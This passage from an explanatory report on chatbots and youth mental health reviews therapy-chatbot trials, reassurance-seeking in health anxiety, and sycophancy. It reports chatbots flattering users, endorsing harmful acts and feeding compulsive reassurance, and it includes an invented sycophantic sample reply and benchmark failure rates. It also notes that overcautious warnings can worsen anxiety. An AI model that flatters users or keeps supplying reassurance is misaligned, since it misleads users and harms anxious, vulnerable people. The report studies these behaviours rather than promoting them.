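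| Shao and colleagues | Another chatbot | −0.17 (2 trials) | −0.19 (2 trials) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | Various | 0.40 (10 trials) | 0.03 (8 trials) |
| Review of 18 trials in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* | Various | 0.26 | 0.19 |

If PHQ-9 depression scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, effects of 0.26 to 0.43 amount to about one to two points. Estimates for anxiety range from almost zero to 0.44. Feng and colleagues found that results varied far more between anxiety trials than chance would explain, so the average effect of 0.37 may not describe any particular chatbot well.

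The highest anxiety estimate probably depends heavily on the Kai trial, which had about 650 students in the two relevant groups. Shao and colleagues included it alongside three other trials, at least two of them pilots, and rate the certainty of the evidence comparing chatbots with waiting lists as low. They took the Kai figures from another paper on the same trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, gives that paper's sample as 995 students and reports nearly the same results. Shao and colleagues rightly count the two papers as one study.

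Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can make its therapy look more effective than it is. People on the waiting list know they have missed out, at least for now, and may put off trying anything else. People with a chatbot expect to improve, get regular reminders and spend time thinking about their problems, all of which might help whatever the chatbot says. To separate the effect of the therapy from these influences, researchers have to give the comparison group something equally engaging.

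The advantage tends to shrink when trials use an active comparison. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in overall distress between chatbots and active comparisons, which included usual treatment. In Shao and colleagues' review, the two trials that compared one chatbot with another tested MYLO, a scripted program for working through problems, against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. MYLO did no better on depression or anxiety. But these trials were small, and their combined result is compatible with MYLO being either considerably better or considerably worse than ELIZA.

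In adults, however, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found about as large an effect on depression against active comparisons as against passive ones. Reviewers may also mean different things by "active". Usual care could mean a course of therapy or one visit to a family doctor, and a chatbot that beats one may not beat the other.

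The pooled figures from Feng and colleagues and Shao and colleagues do not show whether effects last, because both teams used scores from the end of the programme. About half of the trials in Feng and colleagues' review questioned people again two weeks to six months later. Other trials ended with the programme. For example, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* compared a generative version of Woebot with a scripted one in 160 adults. This is a good way to isolate what generated text adds, but the trial followed participants for only two weeks.

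### Hardly any trials in under-18s

The evidence is thinnest for the youngest users. Yaacob, Doheir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, searched for studies of people aged 10 to 24. They found no randomised trials of diagnostic chatbots in under-18s, and mention one of another kind of chatbot in that age group, which was about body image. Therapist-guided online CBT had the most rigorous evidence of the digital treatments in their review. Feng and colleagues' age range starts at 15, but a trial could qualify with an average age of 30, so their results can't replace a trial in teenagers.

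The best evidence on a generative chatbot in this age group comes from a study without a comparison group. Høgsdal and colleagues describe an evaluation of Alongside, an app for school students that combines scripted exercises with replies from the language model Claude. The 116 participants were 10 to 18 years old, averaging 14. Their anxiety and depression had not changed significantly after one month or three. General distress was slightly lower after one month but not after three, when hopelessness was moderately lower.

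Anxiety had fallen after a month among the students who were most distressed at the start. Alongside may help those who need it most, or these students may have signed up during a bad week and would have improved anyway.

The other studies in the review also found modest results. Anxiety scores among 50 college students fell by about 2 points after a week with Wayhaven, but this study also had no comparison group. Moa, a chatbot inside a to-do app, improved students' time management and reduced procrastination more than the app alone did. It had no effect on stress, and 39% of those who talked to it reported illogical replies.

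### What a feasibility study can show

Many new chatbots have been tested only in feasibility studies, which test whether people will use a product and whether a full trial would be practical. For example, in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) offered Safespace to 100 students through a counselling service at a Swiss university, starting in March 2024. Of these, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough to be included in the analysis, and 6 completed the final survey.

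Students in the study wrote to Safespace mostly between 10 pm and 9 am, when counsellors are not at work. Several liked having it between counselling sessions, and one called it "a good in-between option". Five reported technical problems and two forgot about it. Before the study, the researchers had tested the chatbot with 100 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. Some replies contained gibberish and others hinted at a diagnosis, so the team added filters.

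The Safespace study can't show whether the chatbot made anyone less depressed, because it had no comparison group without the chatbot and six final surveys are too few to tell improvement from chance. Students gave most of their feedback through their own counsellors, which may have made them more polite. The finding about late-night use is also weak, since it comes from 20 people who averaged about three sessions each.

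Pinna and colleagues also report that, before using Safespace, 93% of the students trusted its privacy protections and 64% expected it to help. The 64% is therefore not the share of students who found the app helpful.

### From a trial to a teenager's phone

Kuta and colleagues' results suggest that specialised design may matter less for symptoms than one might expect. If a therapy app and ChatGPT do lower depression scores by similar amounts, part of the benefit may come from putting a problem into words and getting an attentive reply. That would be good news for young people who already use ChatGPT for emotional support, but their experience differs from the trial participants' in several respects.

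The participants were 38 years old on average, and none was in psychiatric treatment. They had agreed to a fixed number of conversations, and the researchers emailed them reminders twice a week. Most had a favourable view of AI, and those with the most favourable views were more likely to stay to the end. A 15-year-old who opens ChatGPT after a fight with her parents has no schedule, and she might talk to it for three hours one night and not again for a month.

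Distressed teenagers might benefit more than these volunteers did. Feng and colleagues found larger effects in people who already had symptoms, perhaps because people with few symptoms have little room to improve. Distressed teenagers could also come to more harm, but the trials provide little evidence on this because many excluded the people most at risk. The Kai trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders. Safespace's counsellors did not offer the app to students they considered high-risk, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported thoughts of self-harm.

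Therapy products also restrict what the language model can do. When Safespace detected signs of suicidal thoughts, it stopped generating replies and showed a message the team wrote with university counsellors. It also blocked discussions of diagnosis. Of the 31 trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed, 18 used chatbots with some safety measure, such as a link to a crisis line or a way to reach a professional. Kuta and colleagues relied on OpenAI's built-in safeguards for their ChatGPT group. They recorded no safety incidents, but with 60 people in that group over three weeks, they could easily have missed a problem that affects one user in 200.

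### How much a small benefit is worth

The case for chatbots rests largely on how many people get no help. McBain and colleagues cite figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year and that 40% of them, about 7% of the age group, received no mental health care. Kuta and colleagues cite average waits of more than three months for mental health services. A waiting list is a realistic comparison for people facing that delay, because they would otherwise be waiting.

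Small effects can also add up across many users, since each extra user costs a chatbot's maker little. For example, a university might have 1,000 distressed students and enough therapists for 100. If therapy lowers each student's depression score by 4 points more than waiting would, the total benefit is 400 points. If a chatbot lowers the scores of 500 other students by 1.5 points each, the total is 750. The larger total doesn't make the chatbot a better treatment for any one student, and a severely depressed student may need an improvement of much more than 1.5 points.

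The overall benefit also depends on whether people want the chatbot and whether it works outside a carefully run trial. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested both among patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. The researchers invited 625 patients to a trial of the chatbot Wysa. Only 99 consented, and the researchers randomly assigned 76 of them, two-thirds to Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points in both groups. Thirty people dropped out, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but it found no sign of one. Some of those who declined might have tried the app outside a study.

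Another reason for caution is that the people who build these chatbots often help to test them. Woebot Labs staff co-wrote the Woebot trial, the Therabot trial came from the university that developed Therabot, and the Safespace paper lists the company Safespace Research as an affiliation. The ChatMind trial recruited some participants through another app from the same parent company. Developers know their product best, and few others may be willing to pay for a trial. But they also make many small decisions, such as which comparison to use and when to stop measuring, that can favour the product without anyone being dishonest. Even so, the company's app did only about as well as a free rival in the ChatMind trial's main comparison.

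These studies also provide little evidence about harm. All five apps that Høgsdal and colleagues reviewed had some safety features, and none of the five studies reported that an app had worsened anyone's mental health, but none systematically checked for harm. Averages can also hide harm. If 80 of 100 users improve by 3 points and 20 get worse by 4, the average improvement is 1.6 points, and a trial that reports only that average would look successful.

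## When does reassurance keep anxiety going?

An anxious person who asks for reassurance can feel better after every answer and still be more anxious months later. Psychologists have long described how this happens when people keep asking relatives, doctors or search engines about the same fear, and therapists now report clients who keep asking chatbots. But one good answer can also end a worry permanently. The outcome seems to depend on whether the person wants information or a feeling of certainty, although no experiment has tested this with chatbots.

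### An evening of questions

In an invented example, a 16-year-old boy has a headache and remembers a video about a teenager with a brain tumour. He asks a chatbot about his headache and rates his anxiety from 0 to 10 before each question and after each answer. In its first answer, the chatbot says that tumours are a very rare cause of headaches and lists the warning signs that would mean he should see a doctor.

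| Time | What he asks | Anxiety before | Anxiety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 pm | Could this headache be a brain tumour? | 7 | 3 |
| 10:05 pm | It's only on the left side. Does that matter? | 6 | 3 |
| 10:20 pm | I felt sick on Tuesday. Is that a sign? | 7 | 4 |
| 10:30 pm | Are you sure it isn't a tumour? | 7 | 5 |
| 10:35 pm | The same question, in a new chat | 7 | 6 |

Each answer calms him, but the relief shrinks from four points to one, and he asks again sooner each time. After an hour he is almost as frightened as when he started.

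In the cognitive behavioural account, he notices a sensation, the headache, and takes it as a sign of something he fears, a tumour. He asks the chatbot about it and feels relieved by the answer. Then he starts to doubt it, because he may have left out a detail or the chatbot may have been wrong, so he asks again. Because he is afraid, he also keeps paying attention to his head and finds more sensations to explain. UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, gives the example of a young mother with a numb patch on her face who reads about multiple sclerosis through Google and ChatGPT. As her fear grows, she pays more attention to her body and looks for more tools to check it with.

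Psychologists call the process that keeps this going negative reinforcement, where a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. ("Negative" refers to the removal, not to harm.) This causes no trouble when the problem stays away, as when someone takes a stone out of a shoe, but the boy's fear comes back. Because he credits the chatbot each time, he never learns that the fear might have faded without any answers. Reassurance can also strengthen the belief that the threat needed checking, according to research on health anxiety described in *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026).

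Some people are more prone to this because of intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find any unclear situation distressing. No one can honestly tell the boy there is no chance he has a tumour. Even if he believed the chance was 1 in 50,000, he might lie awake worrying about it, whereas someone who tolerates uncertainty well would go to bed.

### How treatment breaks the cycle

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and repeated acts meant to relieve the distress (compulsions). Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) reports that about 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point and that diagnosis often comes more than ten years after the first symptoms. Many young people with OCD therefore won't know that their requests for reassurance are part of it.

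The main psychological treatment is exposure and response prevention. Someone who fears infection might predict that she will fall ill if she touches a door handle, or that she won't be able to bear not knowing whether it was safe. She then touches it, doesn't wash or ask for reassurance, and waits to see what happens. According to the theory that many researchers now favour, the old fear remains but she learns something new that competes with it, and she learns most when the outcome contradicts her prediction. If someone tells her after two minutes that door handles are safe, she learns much less.

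Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, cite meta-analyses in which this treatment had large effects on symptoms. That is strong evidence for the whole treatment, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from giving up reassurance. They also report that when relatives keep answering a patient's repeated questions, symptoms often worsen and treatment tends to work less well. This also fits the account, though relatives may give in more to people who are more ill.

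Therapists use similar methods for health anxiety, and randomised trials in adults support cognitive behavioural therapy for it. After a doctor has done any necessary examinations, the patient practises delaying or skipping the extra questions and checks, and sees whether the feared outcome happens.

Zaboski and colleagues suggest extending this to chatbots in steps. At first the patient is allowed one question, with no follow-ups and no rewording to get a more certain answer. Later the patient makes small decisions before consulting the chatbot, then without consulting it, and eventually does the same with bigger decisions. The patient would keep using the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. Nobody has tested this programme, and the researchers warn that patients may take their questions to a search engine or a parent instead.

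### Cyberchondria

This cycle existed online well before chatbots. Cyberchondria is repeatedly searching online about health even though the searching causes distress. The questionnaire usually used to measure it also covers disruption of daily life, the wish to discuss findings with a doctor, and mistrust of doctors.

People with more cyberchondria, or distressing online searching about health, tend to have more health anxiety. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (Apostol, Trifu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the correlation at 0.63, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Statistically, differences in one account for about 40% of the differences in the other. Part of the link comes from overlap between the measures, since a questionnaire about distressing health searches will pick up people who worry about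 their health. The correlation also doesn't show which comes first.

*Position* (2025), a paper about overly cautious health answers from chatbots, cites a 2016 finding that people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. Averaging the two groups together would hide both effects.

It is hard to say how many people have cyberchondria. *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Cyberchondria* (Miezah, Adzakpa and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 30.7% to 55.6%, with the highest from technology workers in India. Rates this high probably include a lot of ordinary worried searching. Most of the studies in the review were cross-sectional, and its literature search ended in March 2024, so it provides little evidence about chatbots.

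The best figures for teenagers come from *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents* (Jungmann and Dessauer, 2025), which surveyed 159 people aged 14 to 17 in Germany between April and July 2023. Of these, 83% searched for health topics online, and 11% did so often or very often. They spent an average of about 9 minutes a day on it, out of nearly four hours online. Pain was the most common topic, searched by 69% of those who looked up health topics, followed by mental health at 15%. Fewer than 5% had searched for cancer.

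Of the 132 who searched, 52% reported worry afterwards and 37% anxiety, but 47% reported hardly any feeling and 30% relief (they could choose several answers). Cyberchondria correlated with both health anxiety (0.54, a little lower than in the adult research) and intolerance of uncertainty (0.55).

However, the link between cyberchondria and health anxiety was no stronger in adolescents who found uncertainty harder to bear. This is slight evidence against the idea that intolerance of uncertainty turns searching into anxiety, although a sample of 159 is too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers recruited through social media, schools and a psychology institute's open day, even though the survey is described as population-based in its title. Almost all participants (97%) attended a grammar school, the academic branch of German secondary education, and other German teenagers may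 search differently.

### What a chatbot changes

Zaboski and colleagues list five features that determine whether a source of answers gets in the way of learning to live with doubt: how fast it answers, how certain it sounds, how closely the answer fits the fear, how easy it is to ask, and how often a person can ask before the source refuses. A chatbot scores high on nearly all of these. By the fifth question, the boy's mother would probably tell him they had been through this and he should go to sleep. A search engine would let him keep asking, but it finds pages written for everybody, and he has to work out which of them apply to a headache on the left side after a bad day.

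Some users in Barkhuff's study make these comparisons themselves. She analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. She reworded every post to protect the writers' privacy and excluded those whose writers said they were under 18. One person found that Google also gave reassurance, but that it was less specific than ChatGPT's. A 23-year-old said that without ChatGPT they would be asking their parents all the time. Another person now took their questions to ChatGPT and suspected that this made their friends think they were better.

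That last post points to a particular problem for teenagers. Parents often notice a child's anxiety because the child keeps asking them for reassurance. If the child asks a chatbot instead, the parents may see a calmer child while the reassurance-seeking gets worse.

*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. If one answer in ten mentions a rare, frightening disease, a person who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing it, but a person who asks in ten separate chats has a 65% chance. The people who ask most are therefore the most likely to find something new to fear, even if every answer is reasonable.

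Chatbots also vary in how they respond to reassurance-seeking. In Barkhuff's posts, ChatGPT refused to keep answering one person's repeated questions but encouraged another person's compulsions. Some people see AI answers without looking for them. One user said the summaries at the top of search results pulled them into new obsessions. Videos in feeds can do the same. *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, an interview study, describes a participant who had spent hours every day researching diet and health since seeing videos that linked a favourite food to liver disease.

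Zaboski and colleagues point out that a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage as a chatbot that did so. Some parents come close, and a chatbot that admits doubt may do less harm than they do. Supporting an anxious person can also be hard on friends and relatives. One friend or relative of the man with panic disorder whom Pan and colleagues studied reported sometimes sleeping badly for days out of worry for him.

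### What users, therapists and surveys report

The best-known account from 2026 is that of George Mallon, a 46-year-old from Liverpool. *ChatGPT Is Sending People Into Obsessive Spirals of Hypochondria* (Landymore) retells it from The Atlantic. After a preliminary blood test suggested that he might have blood cancer, Mallon began talking to ChatGPT for hours every day. Further tests showed that he didn't have cancer, but he couldn't stop. He estimated that he had spent at least 100 hours talking to ChatGPT and thought that something in the product should have stopped him.

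As a test, The Atlantic's reporter, Sage Lazzaro, asked ChatGPT one worried question after another. Within minutes, it went from suggesting a check-up to listing the organs that fail in septic shock. Each answer may have been a fair response to her question, but frightened people tend to ask questions that lead towards the worst case.

Four therapists told the magazine that more of their clients were using chatbots to manage health anxiety and that they feared this encouraged constant reassurance-seeking. One of them, Lisa Levine, had already raised this concern in *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025), so the two articles are not independent sources. Newsday describes a client with OCD at a Long Island clinic who had "the worst week of my life" after she began sharing her thoughts with a chatbot, which supported her overthinking. In *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn't Therapy*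 (2026), Saini and Bailen, a psychiatrist and a psychologist, consider this kind of comforting "much more common" than the widely reported cases of chatbots strengthening delusions.

These accounts show that compulsive chatbot use happens, but not how often. Therapists see people whose worry has become a problem, and people who ask a chatbot one question and then fall asleep have little reason to write to a magazine about it. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports a poll of 197 British psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which seven in ten were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. Their concern is informed, but the poll is also limited because it didn't measure what happened to the clients.

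*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* covers 812 adults at a German psychotherapy clinic between October 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of those with an anxiety disorder had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 28% of the other patients, and the difference remained after adjustment for age and sex. Of the 100 patients who wrote about their experiences, some described repeatedly asking whether a symptom could mean a serious illness, such as whether enlarged lymph nodes could be cancer, and one described being unable to stop. But only three of the 812 had a diagnosis of hypochondriacal disorder, an older name for severe health anxiety, so the study provides little evidence about the people this account most concerns.

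Young adults who ask AI about their health are also more anxious than those who don't. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults in which those who asked had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. If 30% of those who didn't ask screened positive, about 39% of those who did would. Like the surveys of emotional support, the study doesn't show that AI causes anxiety.

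The most striking figures come from a survey that the insurer AXA Health commissioned from the polling company Censuswide. It covered 2,000 people in Britain, half of them AI users. AXA Health's *AXA research shows AI is driving people to delay care* reports the following about the users:

- 59% had put off speaking to a health professional because AI reassured them, compared with 23% of non-users who had delayed after other digital reassurance.
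- 59% had become more worried and sought help that they later found they didn't need, compared with 27% of non-users.
- 59% said that one question always or often led to more.
- 37% said that AI had made them more anxious after checking symptoms.
- 78% said that AI had helped them understand medical terms, test results or treatment plans.

The first two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the users had both experiences. That makes it hard to divide users into people chatbots calm and people they alarm. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the differences from non-users, who may worry less or check fewer symptoms. Putting off an appointment is harmless, or even sensible, if the problem is a cold. AXA Health sells access to health professionals, which its release presents as part of the solution, so the figures need to be confirmed by someone without that interest.

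The Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits* found that people who trusted AI more reported smaller increases in anxiety, with a correlation of −0.54. This fits the idea that an answer calms only people who believe it, but people who were frightened by an answer may instead have decided afterwards that it was unreliable.

In October 2026, Aadam and colleagues still described a causal link between generative AI and cyberchondria as "not yet established". Zaboski and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with the learning that exposure treatment depends on. The case against chatbots therefore rests on how closely their answers resemble the human reassurance that is known to cause trouble. That resemblance justifies caution with people who have OCD or health anxiety, but we can conclude little from it about everyone else.

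### When one answer is enough

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed record of both outcomes, because they followed one man's use of ChatGPT over three years. The man is Pan himself, the paper's first author, who is in his twenties and has panic disorder, which brings sudden attacks of intense fear with symptoms that can feel like a heart attack. He used ChatGPT in 31 of the 43 episodes the study covers.

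In one episode his hands and feet went numb, and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that fast breathing lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling on both sides of the body. That explanation lasted. He met similar numbness more calmly afterwards and doesn't recall it troubling him since autumn 2025. (The same conversation also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which current guidance considers unsafe.)

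In another episode he measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour. ChatGPT first told him that a reading of 150/90 was raised but not an emergency by itself. When he reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79, it responded to that word by telling him that he was using a normal number as permission to feel safe, and asked him to stop measuring. The records don't show whether he did.

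Even good information can restart the cycle. After he took a prescribed sedative, ChatGPT listed its serious side effects, and he began watching for those instead. Another time, it told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if his readings stayed within a certain range for two to three days. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said yes and gave him new criteria, which undid its earlier advice.

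Overall he felt less trapped than he had with search engines, and he called friends and family less often during attacks. But he analysed his own conversations, and throughout he had a psychiatrist, a counsellor and medication, which a teenager with undiagnosed panic attacks would probably not have.

Zaboski and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of use apart by asking how the person knew when to stop. Someone who wants help with a task stops when it is done, while someone who wants reassurance stops when the answer feels right, and that feeling may not come or may not last. By this test, the boy's first question was sensible, since he needed to know whether to see a doctor. His second added a detail that a doctor might also have asked about. His fifth added no new detail, and no answer to it could have changed what he should do that night.

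The number of questions someone asks is a poor guide, by itself, to whether reassurance is keeping their anxiety going. A girl who has just learned that she has diabetes may ask twenty in an evening about food, injections and sport, and each answer may help her do something. A question such as "Is this normal?" can also be useful when a symptom has changed but compulsive when nothing has. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users often got into repetitive loops, especially on ambiguous problems such as mental health. Some of them were probably anxious, but others may have kept asking because the answers were unclear.

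### The tenth time

If the boy asks about a tumour for the tenth time and the chatbot reassures him again, he will probably feel better for a few minutes. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer questions that a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have gone on for hours. That would end the reassurance, but a frightened 16-year-old might take silence as bad news, and he might have a new symptom to report. *Position* argues that overcaution, such as adding more warnings and telling him to see a doctor "just in case", can itself feed health anxiety.

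Another possibility is to tell him what is happening, stand by the first answer and say what would change it:

> You've asked about this many times tonight, and you haven't told me anything new since we talked about Tuesday, so my answer is the same. I can't make you completely certain, and asking again will probably help for only a few minutes. You need to get help straight away if the headache suddenly becomes severe, or if you become confused, weak on one side, or feverish with a stiff neck. Otherwise, I suggest leaving the question until morning and telling one of your parents how much it has been worrying you. I can help you work out what to say.

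The reply offers help with a task that has an end and brings in someone who can examine him. It doesn't repeat that he has no tumour or diagnose him with anything. Leaving out the warning signs could be dangerous, but reading them may lead him to start testing whether his neck is stiff, so the chatbot should list them once and briefly.

ChatGPT sometimes does something like this already. Of the 792 replies that Pan and colleagues classified, 97 mainly tried to interrupt the checking and 114 mainly reassured. But in five cases, after a reply that tried to interrupt the checking, the next reply with a clear purpose went back to reassuring. If a chatbot gives in on the eleventh request, the boy learns that he can get reassurance by continuing to ask.

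The chatbot also has to recognize that he is asking the same question for the tenth time. He may have reworded it each time, and if he opens a new chat in a product that keeps no memory of earlier ones, the chatbot has no record that he asked before. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients could instruct a chatbot in advance to decline requests for reassurance, but chatbots don't always follow such instructions, and some patients might start repeatedly checking whether it still refuses.

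## Why do chatbots comfort and agree so readily?

Chatbots comfort and agree readily partly because developers train them to give replies that people prefer, and people often prefer replies that take their side. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In experiments, adults who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and more eager to use it again. Chatbots tend to agree with people when comforting them, though they can comfort someone without agreeing.

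### Training on preferences

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on comparisons between replies:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A person, or another model with written instructions, picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score. It learns to score the preferred replies higher.
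4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a 0.8 lead for A gives 69%.

In an invented example, a 14-year-old boy has to give a talk in class tomorrow. He writes that he feels sick with nerves and asks whether he should tell his mother he's ill. The model produces this reply:

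> Oh no, that sounds awful! You know yourself best, and your wellbeing comes first. It's okay to stay home tomorrow if you need to. I'm proud of you for listening to your body.

It also produces this one:

> Staying home would probably only postpone the talk, and it may feel harder next week. You could practise the first two sentences aloud until you know them. You could also ask your teacher whether you can present to a smaller group.

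A rater who spends a minute on this pair can see that the first reply would make the boy feel better tonight, but can't see him dreading the same talk next week. If 69 of 100 raters choose the first reply, the reward model learns to score it about 0.8 higher than the second, but doesn't learn why they chose it. They may have liked the sympathy and disliked the advice to stay home, but training may encourage both because the first reply contained both.

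Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that found sycophancy to be "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". This explanation is disputed, for instance by *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines where in training sycophancy emerges. Human preferences are also not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made models more sycophantic by training them on friendlier rewrites of existing replies, without further preference comparisons.

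### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with downloadable weights, and dates the tests to between March and August 2025. The researchers used three kinds of material:

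- **Requests for advice.** On 3,027 open-ended questions, models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more than people did. People endorsed it 39% of the time. If the 48% means percentage points, the models' rate was 87%, and if it means a relative increase, about 58%. The paper is unclear on this.
- **Quarrels.** The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the forum had judged to be the poster's fault. Models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
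- **Harmful or dishonest acts.** Models endorsed 47% of these, which included forging a supervisor's signature. There was no human comparison.

The first and third rates cover only replies that took a clear position, typically 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice. For the quarrels, models had to give only a verdict, and because every poster was at fault, every mistake counted as siding with the user. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the 51% shows that the models were bad at recognising when a user was in the wrong, but not that they favoured users over other people.

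A fairer test is to describe the same quarrel from each side and check whether the model tells both people they are right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes such a test. It compares four models in their public apps and through the interface that software developers use, and finds that sycophancy differs between the two. Researchers often test models through the developers' interface, while teenagers mostly use the apps, so published rates of sycophancy may not match what teenagers encounter.

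Comparing chatbots with people also has problems. Strangers on Reddit may judge more harshly than a friend would, and Meng pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that people flatter each other too. According to Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog that quotes the exchange, the researchers replied that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

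### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly assigned the chatbot to treat each person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

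The study had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a conversation, so the critical chatbot may account for as much of the gap as the agreeable one. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case their confidence was not a mistake.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are less worrying. They gave 1,500 people decisions to make, mostly economic ones such as how to invest or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them consulted a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. The researchers think even one-sided advice contained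 useful information. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but left people no further apart than those who had no chat.

The findings may not apply to a teenager's quarrel with a friend. A chatbot can supply facts about investing that the user didn't have, but its only information about the friend is what the teenager typed.

The two papers' findings on what users want also seem to conflict. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the agreeing chatbot, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic version again than the ordinary one. But the ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, so people may like some agreement without wanting more.

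The topic of conversation probably matters too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 adults try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, people who discussed a personal situation with an agreeing chatbot felt more cared for than those who used a neutral one (effect size 0.54), but didn't find its information clearly more useful.

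### Do newer models do better?

Newer models do much better on the older tests of sycophancy, such as whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small trial of these tests on four recent models, in which 22 of 24 sycophancy rates were zero. The tests are now too easy to show differences between models.

There is less progress on subtler measures. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend from 2024 to 2026.

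*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. A language model played a user who pushed back or pleaded over five messages, and another model judged the replies. In 390 conversations designed to lead the chatbot to agree or flatter, the failure rate ran from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends. The researchers wrote each scenario twice and, where possible, kept the version that a DeepSeek model had failed. The rates are therefore higher than everyday use would produce, and more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a teenager will meet the problem.

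### A chatbot that speaks like a friend

Most of these experiments involved adults. The December 2025 study *I am here for you* asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to tell them how that felt.

One chatbot used the language of a friend, writing, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other made clear that it was a machine, writing, for example, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

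| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-like | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Open about being a machine | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out 31 adolescents, 27 of whom didn't want to chat with either. Counting everyone, about 60% preferred the friend-like chatbot.

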